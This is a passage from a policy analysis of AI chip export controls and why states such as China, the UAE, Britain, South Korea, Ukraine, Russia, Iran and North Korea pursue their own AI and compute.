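Beijing began to resist Nvidia's chips with the H20. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, which gave the regulator a reason to be suspicious. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made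 for China.

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20, with more than six times the TPP. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* dates those approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, each with a TPP of about 12,500. If each approved chip had the H200's TPP, the approved chips would provide nearly twice the total processing power of those 910Cs.

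AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far." The US government had already been approving sales for months, so American licences were no longer the only obstacle.

Beijing never published an order against the H200, and its instructions are known mainly through news reports. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Washington was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company,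 but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed 25,000 dollars each, that would be 96,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two people overstated its size. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason.

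CNA attributes China's limits on chip imports to concern about depending on American technology. Beijing could also have feared spying, wanted to protect Huawei's sales, or held out for better chips. Officials reportedly allowed imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but reserved inference for domestic suppliers that can handle it. That policy best fits a concern about dependence or a wish to protect Huawei. A government worried mainly about spying would have little reason to be more lenient about training, because a company's most valuable secrets pass through its training chips. Fear of spying could still explain why officials wanted most of the H200s kept outside the mainland.

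American officials had meant the offer to prolong China's dependence. Kessler said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had concluded by January that China was rejecting the H200 and outmaneuvering the United States.

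Chinese companies, by contrast, behaved much as the access explanation predicts. Teter testified that in early 2026 he sent the draft American security conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other companies. He said that they edited the draft and that he then presented their position on a call with American officials. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. These companies had customers to serve and wanted good chips soon, but their government was willing to make them wait.

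A state that turns down chips it could use now because it might lose them later is acting on fear of dependence, which is a form of need. This is true even if, as a defender of the access explanation could fairly point out, Washington never offered reliable access. It had allowed, blocked and again allowed the H20 within a few months, so a buyer who planned around American chips could lose its supply at any time.

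Beijing's refusal also did less harm than it seems. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, smugglers supplied some more, and officials let in enough H200s for selected training projects. China gave up a lot of compute to protect its chip industry, but it could still build competitive AI models.

### Did the controls buy time or build a competitor?

Supporters of the controls can point to developers who say they lack chips, the high prices on the unofficial market and SMIC's lack of EUV machines. They can argue that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, and that the restrictions made it do so with less compute and worse equipment. Even a temporary delay may be useful if the United States uses it to improve its defences or develop better models.

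Critics think the restrictions gave the Chinese programme the customers it had lacked. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy an unproven Huawei chip when Nvidia sold a better one with more mature software. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, their orders paid for Huawei to improve its chips. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips had cornered the domestic market. However, Beijing was blocking most of the competition by then, so the chips' market share does not show that companies preferred them.

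China wanted a world-leading chip industry before the restrictions. In 2014 its government issued guidelines calling for the main parts of the industry to reach the world's leading level by 2030, and set up the first Big Fund to help. Its 2017 AI plan also listed high-end chips as a weakness. But progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made only 16.7 per cent of the chips the country used in 2021, and foreign companies owned many of those factories.

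It is harder to tell whether the restrictions made the programme bigger. The second Big Fund was about 1.47 times the size of the first. At the same ratio, the third would have raised about 300 billion yuan. It raised 344 billion, about 15 per cent more. That is a small increase for such a large shock, but two earlier funds are a poor basis for a trend. The United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so the second fund may have been partly a response to American pressure.

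A comparison with other industries would be more useful. China also subsidises its own airliners and medical scanners, though it can still buy most of what it needs for them from abroad. If state support for AI chips has grown much faster than support for those industries since 2022, the restrictions probably added to the effort. If support has grown at a similar rate in all of them, China was probably following a general plan to depend less on foreign suppliers. Researchers could also compare AI chips with the simpler chips that China can still import freely.

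How much the controls delayed China depends on how soon it can make its own advanced equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project began about six years before the report, around the time the Dutch stopped ASML from shipping its EUV machine to China, so it is better evidence that China was responding to the loss of equipment than to the 2022 rule.

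China's reaction to the November 2026 rule was mild. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), but a week later it extended a suspension of its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need. It may have judged that China could manage without the rented chips, or that preserving the trade truce mattered more than responding quickly.

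In the same month, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that Washington could let China buy Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer chips have surpassed them. If Beijing then lets its companies buy as many as they like, its refusal of the H200 may have been mostly a way to get a better offer. If it limits Blackwell imports to tasks Chinese chips still can't do, fear of dependence will be the better explanation for the refusal.

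## Why do allied and wealthy states want AI of their own?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and South Korea have much better relations with the United States than China does. They can use most American AI services and buy many American chips, yet all three governments support their own AI projects. At first sight, either strategic need or access could explain this, because the three states may fear depending on others for AI and can afford to develop it.

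### Who has the compute?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of control over AI compute: how much a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies make the chips. The researchers, based mainly at Oxford, searched the websites of nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found AI chips in 132 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres.

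Only 32 countries have these regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number at 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training and nine have hardware only for inference. Brazil is the only such country in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
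|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 26 | 22 | 84 |
| The same regions, by the operator's nationality | 87 | 39 | 6 |
| Share of AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

American and Chinese companies operate 126 of the 132 regions, or 95 per cent. The share is this high partly because the census leaves out smaller local providers and government supercomputers. The census also counts every region equally, whatever its size. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up by October 2026.

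A data centre's operator matters because the operator's home government can give it orders. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent when measured by investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, their share by value was 56 per cent. Domestic companies operated only 11 per cent by value. The data end in 2024 and give no operator for about half the projects, so the percentages are rough. Still, if a government invites an American company to build a data centre, Washington may be able to partly control it.

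### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE wanted AI well before the United States offered it large numbers of chips. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and in September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula used earlier for Mistral's Large 4, almost as many as estimated for Large 4 three years later.

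The United States then extended its chip controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023, compute policy researcher Lennart Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, because it worried that China might get the chips or use them remotely. China responded to the restrictions on it by supporting domestic chipmakers, but the UAE negotiated. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes how Microsoft formed a partnership with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in 2024 with the Biden administration's support.

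The United States made the UAE a major offer when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United States to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, a full campus would hold 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at that rate. The campus would use nearly as much power as the four reactors at the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant can produce.

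The UAE, with about eleven million people, doesn't need this much compute for itself. On the earlier assumptions, about 480 chips could serve ten million people with Large 4. The UAE plans to sell most of the computing power to others, much as it sells oil. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE has capital, energy and land, and it wants an income that will outlast oil.

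The offer of chips therefore cannot explain why the UAE wanted AI, but it probably explains the size of the campus. American licences limit how fast the UAE can fill it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, far fewer than 500,000. The campus is also exposed to regional conflict. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

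### The United Kingdom

Britain's Sovereign AI fund opened on 16 April 2026 with 500 million pounds. It works like a venture capital firm, and the fund's *Backing British AI Startups* lists investments of 1 to 10 million pounds. The government's announcement, DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, says Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" for its prosperity and national security. Ministers also wanted to rely less on "a small number of foreign tech giants", according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*.

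The fund's first investment was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other companies received time on government supercomputers. One of them, Cosine, is developing Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine will train it entirely on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, without starting from anyone else's weights.

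A company backed by the fund can get up to a million chip-hours. If each of Isambard-AI's chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a third of the estimate for Large 4. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 14 times as many. With that much compute, Lumen Sovereign is unlikely to be a frontier model, though it could still be useful for specialised work.

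Cosine's customers mainly want control. The model is meant to run on their own computers, including those with no internet connection, so that ministries, banks and defence companies do not have to send sensitive data to foreign systems. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* gives this as the security reason for the project. BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK are among the companies helping to design the model. Cosine aims to have it ready by the end of 2026, and techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, a supplier's article from October, described it as still in development.

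The government has since put more emphasis on hardware and defence. In November the fund invested in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Twelve days later, the fund and a government fund for national security technology both invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026).

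Britain's spending on sovereign AI is small compared with the foreign investment it has welcomed. In September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest about 31 billion pounds in the country, 62 times the size of its sovereign AI fund.

### South Korea

South Korea has gone further towards a national model. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and his government budgeted about 10 trillion won (roughly 7 billion dollars) for AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national models and gave them chips, data and money. It wanted models at least 95 per cent as good as the world's best and planned to eliminate teams along the way.

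By January 2026 the teams had built large models, including a 519-billion-parameter model from SK Telecom. The ministry then eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry later added Motif Technologies, the developer of Motif 3.

Naver's elimination shows that access to a good foreign component was not enough for the ministry. Alibaba cannot withdraw weights that Naver has already downloaded, so a government that only feared being cut off could have let Naver keep using them. The ministry may have wanted Korean engineers to learn how to build every part, wanted a model that the country could call its own, or distrusted Chinese weights.

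In July 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced a Korean security model to rival Anthropic's Mythos. According to a Register report that SoylentNews reproduced, developers are adding security data to the training of an existing national model, and Bae expected the result by the end of the year. The government has also sought bids for a free chatbot for all residents.

### Four motives

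All three governments give several reasons at once, so what they fund is better evidence than their speeches of which reason matters most.

Fear of being cut off should lead a state to want models it can run without the supplier's permission. Lumen Sovereign and the Korean security model fit this explanation well, but the Emirati campus fits it badly because it relies on continued supplies of American chips and licences.

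A state that mainly wants economic gain should accept foreign partners if they bring in more money. The UAE's campus fits this best. Britain's fund also has a clear economic purpose, but it is limited to British companies, and a foreign supplier may offer a better model for less. The government may hope that the British companies will grow, or it may accept a worse deal for the sake of security.

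Status is harder to identify as a motive because a state can describe a prestigious project as useful. Lee's wish to be in the top three and Cosine's claim to be "first" are both about rank, but a high rank can also attract investors and engineers. The evidence for a status motive would be stronger if a government paid for a large general-purpose model that few people used, when a smaller one would have met its needs.

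Military need is clearest in Britain, where the fund has invested directly in Agon, a defence company. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea with active hackers, so a model that finds software flaws is valuable even if American supply is secure. But neither case shows that an army needs a domestic frontier model, since Agon makes autonomous defence systems and a security model can be much narrower than a general one.

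### The sellers of sovereignty

Companies that sell sovereign AI have also made the case for it to governments. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to CipherTalk's *Sovereign Compute*. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* reports that Nvidia expected 20 billion dollars in sovereign AI sales in 2025. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

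Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined the AI sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and local versions of models, but often shift the buyer's dependence instead of removing it. CIO Dive, reporting on the study, adds that they can further entrench the suppliers, especially when one company's products cover several layers of the AI stack, as Nvidia's "AI factories" do.

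A government may still gain by depending on foreign chips rather than a foreign AI service. A foreign company can cut off access to its model immediately, but chips already in a national data centre keep working even if Nvidia stops selling more. The country cannot easily replace those chips or add to them, however. The gain is smaller if an American company operates the data centre, because the US government could order the company to restrict customers' access.

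Suppliers' marketing can only partly explain why states want their own AI, since the UAE had an AI minister more than six years before Huang's speech and had already released Falcon 180B. Marketing may have had more influence on which products governments bought. Officials who already worry about dependence are receptive to products labelled sovereign, though *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* argues that companies helped shape such priorities in the first place.

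The American government promotes sales too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Egan had made a similar case that month, arguing that the United States should keep frontier training at home and among its closest allies, while supplying other partners with less powerful compute and useful applications. One of her aims is to reduce those partners' demand for their own frontier compute.

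### Can a guaranteed supply replace a national model?

Egan's proposal resembles a nuclear guarantee, which reduces what a state gains from building its own bomb. A dependable supply of foreign models should likewise reduce what a state gains from training its own.

Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 a year to a government, and the best model it could build at home is worth 70. While the foreign model is available, the domestic one adds nothing. If q is the chance of losing the foreign model for a year, the domestic one is worth 70 × q a year as insurance. If it costs 10 a year, it is worth building only when q is above about 14 per cent. If a guarantee reduced q to 5 per cent, the domestic model would be worth only 3.5 a year, less than it costs.

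The same guarantee might not be enough if building became cheaper. If open-weight models reduced the cost to 3 a year, the domestic model would be worth building whenever q was above 4.3 per cent. Better access can therefore make a state more willing to build a model as protection against a small risk. A guarantee also does nothing for a government that wants a domestic model for jobs or prestige.

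Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes making access part of a wider agreement. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear help encouraged weapons programmes, which suggests that sharing chips carries a risk. Access to an AI service may reduce a state's wish to build its own AI, but supplying it with thousands of chips would also help it do so.

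The UAE has accepted such bargains for both technologies. In 2009 it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. The Emirati firm gave up Chinese technology to get American chips, but the UAE did not promise to stop training models. Its research institute released new Falcon models in May 2025, the same month as the campus agreement.

Washington has less leverage over an ally's AI than it had over Taiwan's nuclear programme. No treaty bans countries from training language models, and the United States has not threatened to abandon an ally for doing so. It could still withhold chips, but that would confirm the ally's fear of depending on the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warned that the Biden administration's chip caps could push countries such as India and the UAE towards a rival set of technologies centred on China.

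Britain's small fund and large American investments are roughly what the alliance analogy predicts, because the country gets some protection against losing American supply without trying to replace it. But cost would explain this equally well, since a British frontier model might be too expensive even if the government had no faith in American supply.

### What the restrictions of 2026 changed

Access to the strongest cyber models became less dependable in 2026. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April, initially for a small group of mostly American companies and government agencies. This limited release left European banks and governments unable to test their defences against the model, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The June order then shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a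 splendid start* notes that Washington later lifted the restriction, restoring access.

Several politicians treated the order as a reason to build AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country would be wrong to accept the situation without building more and diversifying, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, called for Britain to develop its own advanced AI. A Ukrainian official said the order had reinforced his ministry's preference for models it could run on its own servers, according to Reuters' *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*.

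South Korea is the best evidence that the restrictions changed what a government did. Bae had said that a country without its own AI would end up depending on someone else, and Sim (2026) connected this remark to the new limits on access in a Korean report on the Mythos export controls. Bae announced the security model within about a month of the order. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fears over foreign access had sped up the government's plans.

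These countries' programmes began before the restrictions. South Korea had chosen its national teams ten months before the June order, and Britain's government had accepted a proposal for a sovereign AI unit in January 2025. Cosine announced its coalition on 8 June, four days before the order. The restrictions seem to have made existing plans more urgent, and in South Korea they gave the national programme a new task. Politicians who already wanted domestic AI also had an obvious reason to cite the restrictions, so budget increases after June would be better evidence of this urgency than speeches.

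### Does race language mislead middle powers?

If the United States and China are in a race, other states may feel they have to join it or choose a side. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that thinking this way harms middle powers. Governments may neglect what their economies need if they wrongly treat companies' fight for market share as a contest between countries. This resembles Ding's argument that countries gain most from using a general-purpose technology widely.

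The Bennett School instead proposes that a country find the points where it is most vulnerable and reduce the risk at each. It recommends supporting open-source models, favouring domestic suppliers in government purchasing, and strengthening competition policy. It cites Vietnam, which combines a domestic champion and research on local language models with foreign partnerships. Brookings (2026) similarly recommends "managed interdependence", with several suppliers and common technical standards that make it easier to switch between them. Complete independence is not a realistic goal, because no country controls every mineral, chip, network and model that AI requires.

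People who see dependence as a security risk, such as Woodward and Rogoyski, reply that trade does not protect a country when one supplier can withdraw something essential overnight. A hospital or cyber defence team that loses access to its model during an attack cannot wait even a few days for a new contract to restore it.

Both sides worry about dependence. The Bennett School itself accuses Washington of using its control over global infrastructure to punish countries that cross it. They disagree about whether a state needs a frontier model to be safe. That depends on how much worse the fallback would be at tasks that cannot be interrupted. The article in Mint says India needs only tools that run on Indian soil and that no foreign order can disable, not its own equivalent of Claude. An older open model would probably be adequate for translating documents or processing tax records, but it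 might not be for defending a power grid against an attacker with the newest model, which is why South Korea's minister chose Mythos as the model to match.

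## What do threatened states with little compute do, and safe states with plenty?

Either need or access could explain the American and Chinese efforts, because each country has a powerful rival and plenty of compute. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for states that face a threat but lack compute, or the reverse. If threats drive pursuit, Ukraine, Russia, Iran and North Korea should work hard on AI despite their shortage of chips. If access drives it, countries with cheap power and many data centres, such as Norway and Iceland, should do more.

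### Ukraine

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion since 2022, and its main military use of AI is in drones. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so Ukrainian firms install software that keeps the drone on the target the pilot has chosen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025) reported that such software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled test. Developers train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips inside the drone.

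Ukraine's lack of large data centres therefore hardly limits this work. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* says that the most basic autonomous weapons use commercially available technology. Dozens of safe countries could build the same software, but few have put nearly as much effort into it. Ukraine had the capacity to make nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Transforming Conflict and Peace*, and the war is the obvious reason it built that capacity.

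Ukraine's language model has been a lower priority. In late 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that all funds had to go to defence in wartime, so the phone company Kyivstar would pay for the model and later give it to the state, according to UNN's *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*. The developers are adapting Google's open-weight Gemma instead of training a model from scratch.

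Danylo Tsvok, who led AI work at the digital ministry, gave RBC-Ukraine (2026) three reasons for the project. He said that foreign models understand Ukraine poorly, that Russia tries to feed them its own account of the war, and that a national model would cost 33 to 40 per cent as much as foreign ones. Only the concern about Russian propaganda comes from the war, and any country with its own language could give the other two reasons. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute publication adds that a government using AI in defence must be able to inspect it, which is easier with open models.

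The model, called Syaivo, is late. The ministry first promised a test version in spring 2026, then planned a launch in November, and now expects to open it to the public in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. InternetUA (2026) describes the hardest task as assembling Ukrainian data from about 90 institutions, including state archives still partly on paper, so a shortage of chips may not be the main cause of the delay.

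In October 2026 the ministry also announced plans for a large sovereign data centre, which it wants private investors to help build (NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026)). If the plan succeeds, Ukraine will have more compute because its government wanted AI, but a researcher who looked only at the later figures could conclude that the government wanted AI because it had the compute.

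### Russia

Russia, like China, provides a rough before-and-after test. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, when its companies could still buy Nvidia chips freely. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments cut off those chips, and many Russian engineers left.

President Vladimir Putin describes the danger as partly cultural. According to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, he told a conference in November 2026 that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. This is a domestic political motive as well as a fear of dependence, since the Russian government already controls much of what its citizens read.

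Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. In October, Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sberbank and Yandex, the country's two main AI developers. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* says the attacks destroyed 11 per cent of Russian capacity, while 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* says they hit sites that hold 11 per cent of capacity. The second account is more plausible, because Yandex has restored access to 97 per cent of the affected customer data. Repairs may still take up to six months, and building underground to avoid further attacks would cost about 40 per cent more.

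Russia kept pursuing AI after losing access to compute. Its companies buy chips, and even ChatGPT subscriptions, through intermediaries in other countries, according to Newsbeast (2025). Sberbank's chief executive discussed buying Chinese chips when he visited China with Putin in May 2026 (Vesti.bg, 2026). Many Russian firms run the Chinese open-weight models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers. We would expect a state acting from strategic need to respond this way to a cut in supply, though the firms also had customers to serve.

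Sberbank has also published the weights of GigaChat Ultra, which has more than 700 billion parameters, about 36 billion of them active at a time. If it trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier for Mistral's Large 4, pre-training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips as fast as those in Britain's Isambard-AI could do that in about 78 days. So even if sanctions left Russia with only a few thousand good chips, it could still have trained such a model. Sberbank says it trained GigaChat Ultra from scratch, but ČT24 reports that leaks and public discussions suggest the leading Russian models draw on Western and Chinese ones.

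Keeping up with the frontier is harder. A Sberbank executive admitted that the national models it offers to friendly governments would at first be slower and in some ways less intelligent than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's. The technology investor Stepan Gershuni estimated that a serious competitor would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions, and said Russian business did not have the money, according to UNIAN's summary of a New York Times report (2026). The Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru (2026) reports that the government's programme for 2025 to 2030 sets aside 70 billion roubles for AI, which is less than 0.9 billion dollars at 80 roubles to the dollar.

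The war has given Russia more reasons to want AI, including a labour shortage that officials hope AI will ease. But it has also reduced Russia's access by using up money, driving away engineers and exposing data centres to attack. In the decision rule, V and C rise while p falls.

Access has also changed what the government requires. A draft law in March 2026 would have required sovereign models to be trained only on Russian data. Large companies objected that nobody could build a good model that way, and the government relaxed the requirement. It was stricter with the defence and oil industries, which cannot use Western open models such as Llama without a thorough audit and changes to the code.

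A state can be years behind in language models and still be a dangerous user of AI. Russia's military and police uses of AI are further along than its chatbots. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), a translation of a Bloomberg report, lists uses in automated censorship, face recognition, propaganda and the control of strike drones. Bloomberg considers it unlikely that Russia can build frontier models, but *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American military purchasing cannot keep pace with Russia's adaptation on the battlefield.

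### Iran and North Korea

Iran's leaders had drawn a lesson about AI from nuclear controls before the country's recent wars. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, warned that foreign powers might set up an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and make countries ask permission to go beyond a certain level in AI. He wanted Iran to master the technology before that happened. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, and the United States attacked it again in 2026, with 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Vision of Humanity.

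American sanctions prohibit sales of advanced chips to Iran, and no reliable public count exists of how many it has. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform built on open-source software. Officials said it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the internet. Since the Iranian government often shuts off the internet, the platform could help it maintain domestic control as well as reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Iranian commanders also say that some of their cruise missiles use AI, a claim outsiders cannot verify.

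Iran's hackers have also used American AI. Google reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. They used it mainly for research, translation and writing, and Google saw no sign that it had given them fundamentally new abilities. They had been attacking foreign networks for more than a decade before Gemini existed, so access to it cannot explain why they started.

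Iran has also attacked other countries' compute. Gardiner's *Competing for the future* mentions Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf. These strikes and Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank make it harder to treat a country's compute as fixed, since an enemy can reduce it.

North Korea has even less access. In 2017 the United Nations Security Council banned exports to it of nearly all machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and said that unmanned systems and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. No outsider has confirmed how well the drones work. Hyuk Kim (2024), writing for the website 38 North, found North Korean research on using machine learning in a battle simulation, and work North Korean scientists had published with colleagues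 in China.

The best-documented North Korean use of advanced AI is fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Some of them could not write basic code or professional English without it. The government had run this scheme for years to earn foreign money, but had previously needed workers with long training. Access to Claude therefore made an existing effort easier to expand.

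North Korea has no known large model, and lack of money is not the only reason. The FBI blamed it for stealing about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Chinese sellers were asking 900,000 dollars for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, and even at that price the stolen sum would buy more than 13,000 chips. But North Korea would have to launder the money, smuggle in the servers and find about 27 megawatts of electricity to run them, at two kilowatts per chip. It may also prefer to spend the money on missiles. There is no public sign that it has tried to build a large AI data centre, but it hid its uranium enrichment programme for years and might be able to hide a data centre too.

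### Norway and Iceland

Chatham House describes cheap, reliable energy as a new advantage for energy-rich middle powers. Norway has abundant hydropower and a cool climate. In July 2025 OpenAI, the data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian firm Aker announced plans to install 100,000 Nvidia chips near Narvik by the end of 2026. Two months later Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2 billion over five years. By comparison, Norway's most powerful public supercomputer, Olivia, has 304 advanced AI chips.

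At the speeds assumed earlier, the planned Narvik chips could in principle repeat the pre-training of Large 4 in about 11 hours, while Olivia would need about a year. Norway would therefore look like a potential AI power if compute were measured by location, even though its government cannot use most of the chips. OpenAI promised Norwegian researchers and start-ups priority access to some of the capacity, which is useful, but the tenants still make the main decisions.

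Norway has not announced a frontier model. Norwegian universities have adapted Mistral's open weights to their language, much as Ukraine is adapting Gemma. Norway's defence ministry published an AI strategy in 2023, two years before the Narvik data centre was announced, so the data centre did not prompt the strategy. Norway's border with Russia better explains its military interest in AI. Norway is safe mainly by comparison with Ukraine, and because it belongs to NATO.

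Iceland is a clearer case of low threat. It has no army. For years its geothermal and hydroelectric plants powered data centres that mined bitcoin for foreign owners. Its government has used AI mostly through American services. It worked with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and in November 2025 it began a trial that gave teachers access to Claude. Iceland trains no frontier model, but with fewer than 400,000 people, it might lack the engineers to do so even if its government wanted to.

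Hosting data centres does not appear to have led either country to pursue more than local language tools and investment. But most of the large AI data centres are new, and Fuhrmann's nuclear research suggests that foreign equipment can have effects years later, because people gain training and officials gain an interest in the technology.

### Canada and Switzerland

Two other rich countries have gone further. In 2017 Canada published what researchers widely regard as the first national AI strategy, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). The strategy began with C$125 million, largely to keep talented researchers from leaving. In 2024 the government promised C$2 billion for compute and up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, get computing power.

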